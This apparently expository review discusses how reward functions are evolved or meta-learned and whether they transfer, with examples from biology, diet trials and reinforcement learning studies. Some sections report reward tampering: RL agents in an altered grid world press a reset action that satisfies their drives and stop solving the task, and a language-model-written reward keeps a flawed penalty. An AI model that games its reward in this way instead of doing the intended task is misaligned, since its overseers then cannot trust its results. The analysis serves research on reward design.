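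The benefits depend on the learner's weaknesses. Dubey and colleagues also gave agents a choice among ten options with random payoffs. A good aspiration level raised the total payoff from 4,384 to 4,649, and one that rose over time raised it to 4,796, but a standard algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain options scored 4,876 without aspiration. When the ten options were nearly equal, aspiration made no difference to the payoffs and only lowered the internal reward, which the researchers assume, for the sake of argument, stands for happiness.

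These results show that the two habits can help a simple learner, but they aren't evidence that human ancestors acquired them for that reason. The best aspiration level also differed between worlds. It was 0.9 where the agent could stay at the food and 0.05 where it couldn't, and performance fell when the level was too high.

### Old rewards in new surroundings

An animal whose surroundings change faster than its genes is like an agent that keeps an aspiration of 0.9 in a world where 0.05 would be best. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a cue that once led animals to something useful now leads them into harm. Such cases are natural tests of transfer, but the reward isn't always the cause of failure. The animal may have learned the wrong thing, or it may do badly in the new surroundings even though its reward still tracks what it used to track.

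In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. The researchers put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. The males stayed until somebody removed them. A smooth wine bottle of a different brown attracted none.

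The cue clearly misleads the beetles, since the bottle has the colour and texture that used to indicate a female. It is less clear whether reward is involved, because the males may simply have an inborn response to brown, bumpy, shiny things. If bottles were rewarding, a male should learn to return to places where he had found one, as monkeys learned to press a bar for a view through a window. Without that test, the beetles are not clear evidence of a misplaced reward.

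Human diets allow better experiments. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported a trial in which 20 adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks. Participants spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals, and two weeks on minimally processed food, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and participants ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the minimally processed diet.

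The two menus contained the same amounts of sugar and fat, and the participants rated them about equally pleasant. This counts against the popular explanation that people inherited a liking for sugar and fat from ancestors who seldom had enough of either. Keramati and Gutkin's bonus T would represent such a liking. The participants did eat the ultra-processed food faster, and its solid items held more calories per gram. If fullness signals are delayed, a fast eater takes in more before they arrive, even when the reward for each mouthful is the same. On this explanation, the liking for food works as it always did, but people take in more calories from soft, dense food before fullness turns that liking off.

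Later trials had mixed results. In 2024 Hamano and colleagues reported on nine overweight Japanese men who spent a week on each kind of diet. The men ate about 810 calories a day more on the ultra-processed one, gained 1.1 kilograms more and chewed less. In 2025 Samuel Dicken and colleagues published a trial with 55 adults in England, who received food at home for eight weeks on each diet. Both menus followed national guidelines for healthy eating. People lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

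Minimally processed food had the advantage in both trials, but people gained weight on Hall's ultra-processed menu and lost weight on Dicken's. The participants' inherited tastes can't explain that difference. The menus probably explain a good part of it, although the trials also differed in length, setting and what people ate beforehand.

Drugs may distort the reward signal itself. Many researchers hold that drugs such as cocaine and nicotine raise dopamine in circuits that evolved to reward food and sex, and so falsely signal success. Learning could make this worse. A meal stops producing a prediction error once an animal expects it, but a drug that adds to the dopamine signal directly might keep the error above zero however well the animal predicts the dose. The animal's estimate of the drug's value would then keep rising.

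Critics object that these drugs are not new. Nicotine, cocaine and morphine are plant toxins that evolved to stop animals from eating the plants, and mammals have had a very long time to adapt to such poisons. Humans have enzymes that break nicotine down and bitter receptors that detect it. In a 2004 study by Joseph DiFranza and colleagues, 69 per cent of participants rated their first inhalation of smoke as bad, and 72 per cent said it made them not want to smoke again. Sullivan and colleagues argued in 2008 that a brain with these defences should treat such plants as dangerous, and that a theory in which drugs simply imitate food can't account for this.

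The objection is strong against the claim that drugs exploit a brain with no experience of them, but weaker against the same claim about modern doses, because leaves don't deliver purified cocaine to the bloodstream in seconds. An unpleasant first cigarette is also compatible with a dopamine signal that teaches people to smoke, because a drug can taste foul and still reinforce whatever came before it. Surroundings also matter. Rats that can choose between cocaine and sufficiently sweet water tend to choose the water, so the drug does not overpower every other reward, and heavy use in a bare cage may partly reflect the lack of anything else to do.

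### Testing a story about selection

In *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* (2008), Watson and Platt write that ethology, the evolutionary study of behaviour, assumes that selection shapes behaviour and the brain structures behind it. *Updating dopamine reward signals* likewise starts from the idea that rewards contribute to evolutionary fitness. This is a sensible starting point, but critics have long complained that a clever biologist can think of an advantage for almost any trait, so an evolutionary explanation of a particular reward needs its own evidence.

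Few evolutionary explanations are as testable as the one for the loss of sweet taste. Biologists know the gene involved and can see whether it works, and many lineages changed diet independently. They can therefore test the prediction that meat-eaters lose sweet taste, which fails for ferrets. It is still unclear whether the loss helped cats or merely did them no harm. Explanations of human habituation are harder to test because no one knows which genes it depends on and there is only one human lineage.

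Rival explanations of habituation can still be tested against each other. Dubey and colleagues suggest that habituation helps learning. Some economists suggest instead that the brain can register only a limited range of satisfaction and can't tell very similar amounts apart, so it does better to adjust its scale to the rewards currently on offer. If so, the response to a given difference in reward should depend on how much the available rewards vary. Schultz describes this pattern in monkeys, whose dopamine responses are scaled in units of standard deviation. An extra drop of juice produces a larger response when rewards vary little than when they vary a lot. Dubey and colleagues' formula doesn't require this scaling, so the finding favours the economists' explanation, though both explanations could be true.

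### What reward is in a human mind

All of this assumes that people have something that corresponds to a reward function. In a standard learner, the reward is both the signal that updates the agent's estimates and what the agent is trying to get. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that these two roles may not belong together, because the signal has to be simple enough to be innate, while the aim has to be something a person could live for.

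One view, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, identifies reward with innate signals for things like food, sex and injury. It fits the dopamine evidence well, but it also implies that people pursue science or love only as a means to more of those signals. If the signal is the aim, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. Most people regard this kind of reward tampering, often called wireheading, as a disaster.

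The alternative is that reward consists in reaching goals, including ones people acquire. In 2019, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed a version of this view, in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states and try to reduce the distance between them. Their proposal extends Keramati and Gutkin's account beyond hunger and thirst. A mathematician who wants to prove a conjecture would then be rewarded by proving it. De Font-Reaulx replies that learning a new goal itself requires something to aim at, which goals were supposed to provide. He also doubts that a wish to prove a theorem plays the same role in the mind as a response to calories.

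He proposes that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, a quantity that the mind represents and tries to increase. A pleasant taste gives evidence about basic value just as light on the retina gives evidence about how far away a tree is, and people who look at trees are not interested in their retinas. A drug produces misleading evidence, much as an optical illusion does, and a person who knows this can discount it. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without having tasted anything.

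The doughnut example is compatible with both views, because a nativist can say that the label predicts future discomfort, which a planner would take into account. Addiction is harder for evidentialism to explain, because many smokers know what nicotine does and still want it. De Font-Reaulx could answer that illusions also persist after people understand them, but then knowing that the signal is false protects people less than his comparison suggests.

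De Font-Reaulx shows that an ordinary learner can still reach the right estimates if its signals are correct on average in every situation, but not if they are systematically wrong. He gives the example of a mind whose basic value depends on healthy eating but whose signal follows sugar. Evolved rewards are likely to be wrong in this way. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, selection favours a liking for food that differs from the food's true worth, because the bias makes up for the agent's other mistakes.

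That would not be a problem for de Font-Reaulx's view if basic value is something other than descendants, and he defines it only by its role in motivation. He compares it to holiness for a man who devotes his life to being holy. The man's psychology makes sense whether or not holiness exists. But if basic value is neither fitness nor the signal, something else must determine what a person's signals are evidence of, and selection on rewards does not by itself explain what that is.

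## Tests of whether a selected reward carries over to new agents and tasks

A liking for grain that evolved in one barn will help a rat in the next barn, as long as grain still feeds rats there. It may help less if the rat has a different body, or if the food is berries behind a latch. Researchers can test this directly with artificial rewards by selecting a reward in one set of worlds, keeping it fixed, and giving it to new learners in different worlds.

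The mildest change is a new layout from the same distribution, such as a barn with the grain in a different corner. The box world of Singh and colleagues already included this change, because each reward had to work across six layouts. The agent can also have a new body or learning algorithm, such as a rat with different muscles or a different rule for correcting its estimates. If the dynamics change, the same action in the same place has different consequences, for instance because the floor has become slippery. A new task changes what the agent has to achieve.

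These categories overlap. Reinforcement learning treats muscles as part of the environment, so a new body also changes the dynamics. A reward can carry over and still be a poor thing to inherit, so a useful test compares it with alternatives such as the task's own reward, a general bonus for novelty, or an inherited behaviour.

### Training a reward through the agent's learning

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) adopted the optimal reward problem but represented the reward with a neural network instead of choosing from a list of candidates. A network has too many weights to try every setting, so they calculated which way to adjust each weight.

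Each simulated lifetime consists of many episodes, or separate attempts at a task. The agent starts the lifetime with a random policy and never learns directly from the task's reward. After every step, the reward network produces an internal reward, and the agent adjusts its policy to collect more of it within an episode. The reward network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. Its input is the history of the whole lifetime so far, including the task rewards.

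Write θ for the weights of the agent's policy π and η for the weights of the reward network. The meta-gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift η, is

∇_η J = E[ G × ∇_θ log π(a|s) × ∇_η θ ]

J is the average lifetime return, and G is the task reward still to come in the lifetime. The last factor measures how a small change in the internal reward would have changed the agent's policy through learning. The middle factor measures how that change in the policy would have altered the chance of the action a that the agent took in state s. If the action led to a high G, the method shifts η so that future agents learn to take it more often.

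The calculation is easy to follow for a rat with one policy weight, θ, and one reward weight, η. The rat goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half at θ = 0. Food lies only to the right, and η is the internal reward for going there. On average, one learning step with a learning rate of 1 moves θ from 0 to η/4. Near θ = 0, the chance of a meal rises by 1/4 per unit of θ. The meta-gradient is therefore 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, so raising η from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of the next meal by about 0.006. Sorg and colleagues also adjusted rewards by gradient, but in their method the reward changed behaviour through planning rather than learning.

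An exact calculation would have to trace each effect of η through every later policy update, and a lifetime can contain thousands of them. Zheng and colleagues truncate the calculation after five updates. In the smallest of their worlds, where the agent updates its policy every four steps, this covers only 20 steps. To see further, they train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, which estimates how much task reward the rest of the lifetime will bring:

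G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_n + γⁿV

Suppose an agent tries an unfamiliar object and loses 0.5. If it learns to leave that object alone, it will do better in later episodes. V can include that benefit, which the return over the next few steps leaves out. But V accounts only for the later consequences of the agent's current actions, so the method still ignores how η influences updates after the fifth.

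The lifetime return also gives little weight to distant rewards, because the experimenters used a discount rate of 0.99. A task reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Rewards therefore carry significant weight across ten or more episodes when an episode lasts at most 10 steps, but perhaps across only one or two when it lasts 100.

### What the learned rewards contained

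Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward for each of four grid worlds, updating each one 200,000 times on batches of 64 parallel lifetimes. They then froze each reward and used it to train new agents.

In the first world, the agent looks for an invisible goal in four rooms. The goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Agents learned faster with it than with the task reward, or with the task reward plus a bonus for rarely visited places. That bonus helped agents search but kept attracting them to new places after they had found the goal.

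This is stronger evidence than the experiment with the bird and the hidden worm, where the search only set the weight of a reward the experimenters supplied. Here training produced something like curiosity, along with a rule for when to stop exploring, without anyone writing a term for novelty. As with the bird, though, some of the benefit may come from memory, because the reward network's memory covers the whole lifetime and the comparison agents had no such record of earlier episodes.

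The second world has three objects, and an episode ends when the agent touches one. In each lifetime, A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always chose C would earn 0.25 per episode on average. An agent that knew whether A or C was better would earn about 0.40, but it has to risk touching A to find out. In one lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward led the agent to A in the first episode, C in the second, and A from then on. It discouraged visits to B throughout. Agents did nearly as well as a hand-designed strategy that tries A, tries C, and then sticks with the better one.

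The third world adds a key, which the agent must pick up before it can open any of three boxes. Because the key, the boxes and the agent start in random places, there are more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. Agents given the learned reward went to the key first, although the key itself is worth nothing, and again performed near-optimally.

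In the fourth world, objects A and C swap values every 250 episodes, so the agent has to switch from one to the other. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still better. This made the agent's choices more random, so it switched quickly when the swap came. The reward had encoded the timing of the swaps in the worlds that produced it. If the values swapped after 300 episodes instead, the same reward would probably disrupt a good policy too early, but the experimenters did not test this.

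The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered. A reward network that received only the present step as input did much worse, because it had no record of what the agent had already tried. Training the reward to raise the return of each episode, rather than of the lifetime, also did worse in the three worlds with objects. Trying A can end an episode with a loss, so training on the return of each episode penalises the attempt.

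### The same reward in a different agent

These results all show transfer to new lifetimes from the same distribution, which is also possible with inherited behaviour. Zheng and colleagues compared their rewards with two methods that pass on a policy. MAML provides starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few learning steps. RL² provides a recurrent policy whose memory lets it adapt during the lifetime. Both did well from the first episodes because their agents already knew how to move around the grid. Agents with the learned reward started from random policies, so they were behind at first. They eventually overtook MAML and roughly matched RL², but RL² did better over the whole lifetime.

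The ranking of the methods changed when the experimenters changed the agent. In the world with three objects, they reversed the actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. Policies from MAML and RL² then performed poorly, but new agents still learned well from the reward. The reward also helped agents that had four additional diagonal moves. Q-learners also learned from a reward that the experimenters had trained with actor-critic agents, which adjust a policy directly.

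Some of these tests are more demanding than others. An agent that starts with a random policy has not yet learned what any action does, so reversing the action labels doesn't affect how well it learns, as long as the internal reward depends on where the agent ends up and not on which action took it there. A reward of this kind is guaranteed to carry over, and Zheng and colleagues say that theirs is of this kind. The tests with diagonal moves and Q-learners are better evidence because those agents learn differently.

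The experimenters also describe the results as transfer to new dynamics. Reversing the actions changed what each action did, but the walls stayed where they were, objects still ended the episode, and nothing new happened when the agent touched them. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the reward would transfer to a world where boxes open without a key or the floor is slippery.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish knowing what to do, which a reward captures, from knowing how to do it, which a policy captures. A reward affects behaviour only through learning, so it takes time to help, but it can still help an agent that has to do the same thing in a new way. A policy works immediately but may fail when the agent's body changes. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that passing on a reward is generally better.

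Whether an agent does better with an inherited policy or an inherited reward depends on how likely its body is to change and how many episodes it has. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent with an inherited policy scores 0.4 per episode in a familiar body and always 0 in a changed one. An agent with an inherited reward scores 0 for 20 episodes while it learns, and then 0.4 per episode in either body. Over 50 episodes, the first agent scores 20 or 0 and the second scores 12, so the inherited reward is better on average only if the chance of a changed body is above 40 per cent. Over 1,000 episodes, the first scores 400 or 0 and the second scores 392, so the chance only has to be above 2 per cent.

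### Later rewards, and rewards from demonstrations

Later work has mostly tested transfer to new tasks similar to the training tasks. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) trained a reward network without meta-gradients, treating the learner as a black box. The network had access only to sparse task rewards, which arrive rarely. New agents learned unseen tasks from the same distribution much more successfully with the network's rewards than with the sparse ones. The method requires a long, resource-intensive training phase beforehand, on tasks that share structure with the later ones.

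A selected reward can also overfit its training levels. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes addressing this with held-out evaluation, a standard method in machine learning. Agents learn from a candidate reward on one set of levels, and the outer loop scores that reward by how well the resulting policies perform on a second set that the agents did not train on. A reward that only helps agents memorise the first set should therefore score poorly.

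Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour, suggests that a reward does not necessarily transfer better than a policy. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), inverse reinforcement learning struggled to recover a transferable reward from demonstrations of a single task, where many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. This happened even though the true reward, for moving a point on a robot arm at a certain speed, did not depend on the task and so should have been easy to reuse.

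*BC-IRL* (2023) is closer to selection. It adjusts a reward until a learner trained on it behaves like the demonstrator, using imitation as the criterion instead of fitness. It aims to find rewards that work in new settings without new demonstrations. In both cases, transfer depends on how the researchers found the reward and on the variety of situations they used.

### Curiosity as a short program

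A reward network that takes pictures of a small grid as input can't be used on a walking robot whose sensors report joint angles. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by searching over programs instead of network weights. The building blocks of these programs include small neural networks, memory buffers and measures of distance. Only the procedure for computing the reward carries over to a new environment, where the program's networks are reshaped to fit the input and trained from random weights.

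Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven operations and removed duplicates and programs that could not work, which left about 52,000. They scored programs in a simple grid world by the number of different cells an agent visited in its lifetime. Another algorithm used a program's operations to predict how well it would do, so they could start with the promising programs and run only half of them. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics processor.

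The best program has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state, and rewards the agent for moving between states where the predictions differ:

internal reward = distance between the prediction for the new state and the prediction for the old one

Suppose there are two actions and the network predicts a probability for each. If it predicts 0.9 and 0.1 in one cell and 0.2 and 0.8 in the next, the reward for moving between them is about 0.99. If it predicts 0.5 and 0.5 in both, the reward is zero. Alet and colleagues found no earlier proposal of this kind, and they guess that the idea had seemed too simple to work.

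They then tested the 2,000 best programs on two new tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum. The agents received lists of numbers instead of images, and their lifetimes were 15 to 20 times longer. More than 90 per cent of the programs that had done significantly well in the grid also did well in each of these tasks. They tested the best 16 on two simulated walking robots, the ant and the hopper, whose actions are continuous forces. The table shows the range of one standard deviation around the average score.

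| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods designed by people | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs clearly beat meaningless rewards and did about as well as the methods that people had designed. This is transfer to new senses, new actions and new tasks all at once. The spacecraft is a weaker test than the others, however, because the experimenters had already used it to search for a formula that combines curiosity with the task's reward:

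combined reward = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

Here i is the curiosity reward, r the task reward, t the time so far and T the length of the lifetime. At the start, the combined reward is just i. At the end, it is close to r if i is small. But if i is still 1 at the end, the combined reward is 0.5 when r is 0 and only 1 when r is 1, so the agent can still earn reward by pursuing curiosity instead of the task.

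*Exploring Meta-learned Curiosity Algorithms*, a later re-test published in ICLR Blogposts, raises doubts about whether the selected rewards carry over. It reports 30 training runs for each of two curiosity rewards from the search. In an empty grid like the one used for selection, both performed about as well as curiosity methods designed by people, but they did worse in a world called deep sea. There the agent has to choose "right" ten times in a row, with a small penalty each time, to reach the treasure. An agent acting at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Both curiosity rewards also rose during training, although they should fall as the agent learns.

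A simplified version of the second program, whose reward did fade, performed much better in the deep sea environment. The re-test used a plain weighted sum instead of the combining formula, and ICLR Blogposts notes that the code may contain a bug. Even so, the original search scored programs on the number of cells visited, and an agent can visit many cells without its curiosity reward ever fading.

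### Drives on a third task

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a search for drives attached to events that occur in many tasks. These drives fall between a general curiosity program, which has no information about keys, and a reward network trained on keys, which can't be used outside its grid. Metoyer published the search settings, predictions and statistical tests before running the search, which makes it harder to select only the favorable results afterwards.

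The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. An agent has four needs, for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something and toggling a door or box. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. An event reduces its need by a certain relief, and a need may refill over time. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the internal reward at each step is the fall in a drive, here called V:

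V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The search covered four weights, four reliefs and four refill rates, twelve numbers in all. Agents learned from the sum of the internal and task rewards using PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

Metoyer compared two search methods, with 120 candidates each. One drew candidates at random, and the other, CMA-ES, drew each new batch from around the best candidates so far. Each candidate was used to train three agents on each of two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. UnlockPickup also requires unlocking a door with a key. Fitness was the mean area under the learning curve, which is the agent's success rate averaged over training.

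The reward selected from CMA-ES has positive weights on all four needs, and only the need for new views refills. The first pickup in an episode empties its need and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16, and later pickups give none. The first drop gives about 0.24 and the first toggle about 0.10. An agent can collect at most 0.64 of internal reward in an episode. The refilling need does not raise this limit because the reward is a change in V, so each rise in the need subtracts as much reward as relieving it later adds.

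Metoyer then tried the frozen rewards on KeyCorridor, a task not used in the search. The agent must open a side room to find a key, then unlock another door to reach its target. For comparison, other agents learned from the task reward alone, from the task reward with a novelty bonus, or from an older reward Metoyer had built by hand. Each figure in the table comes from 20 training runs, and a run counts as solved if its success rate averages at least 90 per cent at the end.

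| Reward | KeyCorridor (new task): area | Solved | DoorKey: area | Solved | UnlockPickup: area | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 | 0.837 | 20 | 0.349 | 8 |
| Selected from random search | 0.298 | 0 | 0.867 | 20 | 0.294 | 3 |
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 | 0.286 | 8 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Task reward and novelty | 0.064 | 0 | 0.603 | 17 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Hand-built | 0.768 | 20 | 0.903 | 20 | 0.073 | 1 |

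The reward from CMA-ES helped a great deal on the new task. Agents with the task reward alone almost never succeeded, and adding novelty helped little. But only 4 of the 20 runs with the CMA-ES reward ended with a reliable solution, compared with all 20 with the hand-built reward.

The hand-built reward had an advantage on KeyCorridor because Metoyer had specified which events matter there. It gave reward only for picking up a key and for opening the door that started out locked. The selected reward gives reward for the first door the agent opens, whichever door that is. Metoyer suggests that the side room's door uses up this reward, so nothing draws the agent to the locked door afterwards. The records don't include door events, so this explanation remains untested. The needs in the hand-built reward also refill, which could explain part of the difference. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-built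 reward covered pickups and toggles in general, it did much worse than the selected one.

On the tasks used for selection, the statistical tests found no advantage for the selected CMA-ES reward over the one selected from random search. Metoyer had picked each from three finalists by training more agents on those tasks, and in these additional runs the random-search reward had the higher average, at 0.632 against 0.596. On the new task, the random-search reward was clearly worse, so fitness on the old tasks did not indicate which of the two would transfer better.

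The top CMA-ES candidate's search score was also unreliable, falling from 0.707 on its first six runs to 0.587 on 20 fresh ones, possibly because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates. Random search may have kept up with CMA-ES because a few yes-or-no choices mattered most. Good candidates tended to have positive weights on pickups and toggles and no refill for either. About one random draw in 16 has all four features, so 120 draws would include about seven or eight such candidates.

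All of this evidence about transfer comes from one new task, which resembles the old ones. It has keys, doors and the same 7-by-7 view, and the learning algorithm is the same. Metoyer had also chosen it by a rule that excluded tasks on which the ordinary rewards worked very well or hardly at all. The result is good evidence that a reward for handling keys and doors helps with another key-and-door task, but it doesn't show whether it would help with less similar tasks.

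### A shortcut the search never saw

Metoyer also changed DoorKey, a familiar world, in a way that no candidate had encountered. MiniGrid's "done" action normally does nothing in these tasks, but in the altered version it set all four needs to zero, so the agent could satisfy its drives without touching a key or a door. This is reward tampering, because the agent changes the reward function's inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

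New agents learned from the CMA-ES reward with and without the reset. Without it, the mean learning-curve area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. That area was also lower than the 0.286 for agents that learned from the task reward alone, but those runs used different random seeds, and Metoyer had not registered a test of that comparison.

Even with the reset, the best plan is to press once at the start and then solve the task. Pressing earns the full 0.64 of internal reward, and reaching the goal by a typical shortest route of 17 steps earns about 0.98 more. An agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.64 in total.

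*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier study of the hand-built reward, found the same problem in more detail. Agents with a reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The reward's optimum still required reaching the goal, but the learner didn't find it. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than an agent could earn without reaching it. In a simplified grid, the best plan with the reset earned only 0.012 to 0.048 more than the best plan without it.

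The way the drives are calculated suggests why. A press at the start of the episode empties the needs for pickups, drops and toggles, and in the CMA-ES reward these never refill. The key and the door then give no reward, so the agent loses the guidance that would have led it towards the goal. This would explain a fall to the level of agents with only the task reward, but not a fall below it.

Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among seven actions. Their behaviour was still close to random overall, and they collected an average internal reward of 0.637 per episode, nearly the maximum. With the hand-built reward, a penalty of 0.1 for each press restored learning in every run.

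Metoyer concludes that selection can remove only failures that occur in the worlds used for selection. The formula for the drives allows a reward that would have discouraged pressing the reset. In one such reward, pickups have a weight of 0.6 and toggles 0.4, and a single event empties either need. New views have a weight of −0.5 and drops −1, with no relief or refill for either. Without a reset, the last two needs stay at 0.5 and don't affect the agent. With a reset, pressing it at the start changes the reward by 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 1), a loss of 0.125.

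In the worlds Metoyer used for the search, that reward and one with zero weights on views and drops would produce identical behaviour and fitness, so the search had no basis for selecting the safer one. Natural selection has the same limit, since there were no beer bottles on the ground while the jewel beetles' response to females evolved. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits, such as a reset, to the worlds used for selection, and choosing tasks that differ more in structure. The two rewards could then differ in fitness, but only through exploits that somebody had thought to include.

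## Evolving rewards for deep networks, with and without language models

Searching for a reward function takes a lot of computation because an agent has to learn from every candidate. Singh and colleagues could test 54,000 reward functions because their simulated animals lived on a six-by-six grid. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) searched for rewards for a simulated self-driving car, and training agents on 16 candidates took about 50 hours on 16 powerful graphics processors. At that rate, 54,000 candidates would take about 19 years.

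Some researchers get around this by changing the rewards while the agents are still learning, so that each candidate doesn't need a new lifetime. Others have a language model write the candidates, so that the search needs far fewer of them.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena and changed their rewards during training. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. Every game has a new map, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents see only the pixels on the screen and receive game points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base.

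Fitness here is winning, but a single win or loss after thousands of actions gives a learner almost no information about which actions mattered. Each of the 30 agents in the population therefore had its own internal reward, with a separate weight for each of thirteen game events. In the inner loop, the agents played with and against one another and learned from these rewards. In the outer loop, mutated copies of better agents replaced those doing badly. A copy inherited the reward weights, settings such as the learning rate, and its parent's trained network. Inheriting the network saves a great deal of training, but animals don't inherit what their parents learned.

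On maps that were new to both sides, pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. Two professional games testers practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents and still won only a quarter of their games.

The reward weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later, that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end, which fits the larger penalty. These changes are consistent with Kanagawa and Doya's suggestion that a beginner and an experienced forager may need different rewards.

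It is harder to tell how much the evolved rewards contributed to the agents' skill. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a simpler agent. It learned nothing when rewarded only for winning, and with hand-tuned rewards for game events it improved but levelled off below strong human players. This shows that the agents needed more frequent rewards, but not that evolving those rewards was better than tuning them by hand, because the full agents also had a more elaborate network, a population of partners and opponents, and evolved learning settings. A comparison that isolated the evolved rewards would keep all of that and fix the thirteen weights at hand-tuned values.

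### Rewards that favour the group

Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) uses two games that pose a harder problem, because an individual can gain at the group's expense. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where players have picked too many.

Suppose cleaning the river lowers the cleaner's payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of each of five players, including the cleaner, by 0.5. The group gains 1.5, but the cleaner loses 0.5. Selection among players within a game will therefore favour those that find cleaning unrewarding, even though a group of such players gets no apples.

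The researchers found two ways to evolve cooperation. The first was to match similarly cooperative agents with each other, which was enough when agents had honest signals of how cooperative the others were. The second, which worked more generally, was to have all the players in a game learn from one shared reward network, selected for how well the whole group did. The players' policy networks evolved separately and kept switching between reward networks.

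The evolved rewards differed between Cleanup and Harvest, so a balance between self-interest and group interest that suited one game might not have suited the other. Rosseau and colleagues had written relatives' payoffs directly into their agents' reward, whereas here selection found the weights. However, the experimenters had arranged for selection to act on groups or on matched partners. The result shows what kinds of selection can produce cooperative rewards, but not how often they occur in nature.

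### Reward programs written by a language model

Genetic programming changes reward programs at random. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to change them. GPT-4 reads a short description of a task and the code that defines the simulated robot and its surroundings, then writes 16 reward programs. A separate agent learns from each program, and a task score, such as the agent's success rate, determines which program is best. GPT-4 then receives that program and a record of how each of its terms and the task score changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, producing 400 programs for each task.

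In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. The original program gave a reward of e^(−20d), where d is the object's distance from the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and a revision changed this to e^(−30d). At a distance of 0.1, the reward fell from about 0.14 to 0.05, so the agent had more to gain by completing the turn.

Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5, but the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It is almost 0.2 per step just above the limit and only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A flaw like this can survive selection as long as the agents that learn from the program still get good task scores.

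Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. They report that its rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. In their more detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83 per cent, so the headline figure appears to include ties. The learning settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose the best of 400 programs using the same score as the final comparison, and the experts probably tried far fewer.

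Hazra and colleagues object that Eureka keeps only the best program from each round, so the search may settle too early on one kind of reward. They also point out that Eureka needs a task score. For a task like driving well, anyone who could write an adequate score could probably write an adequate reward.

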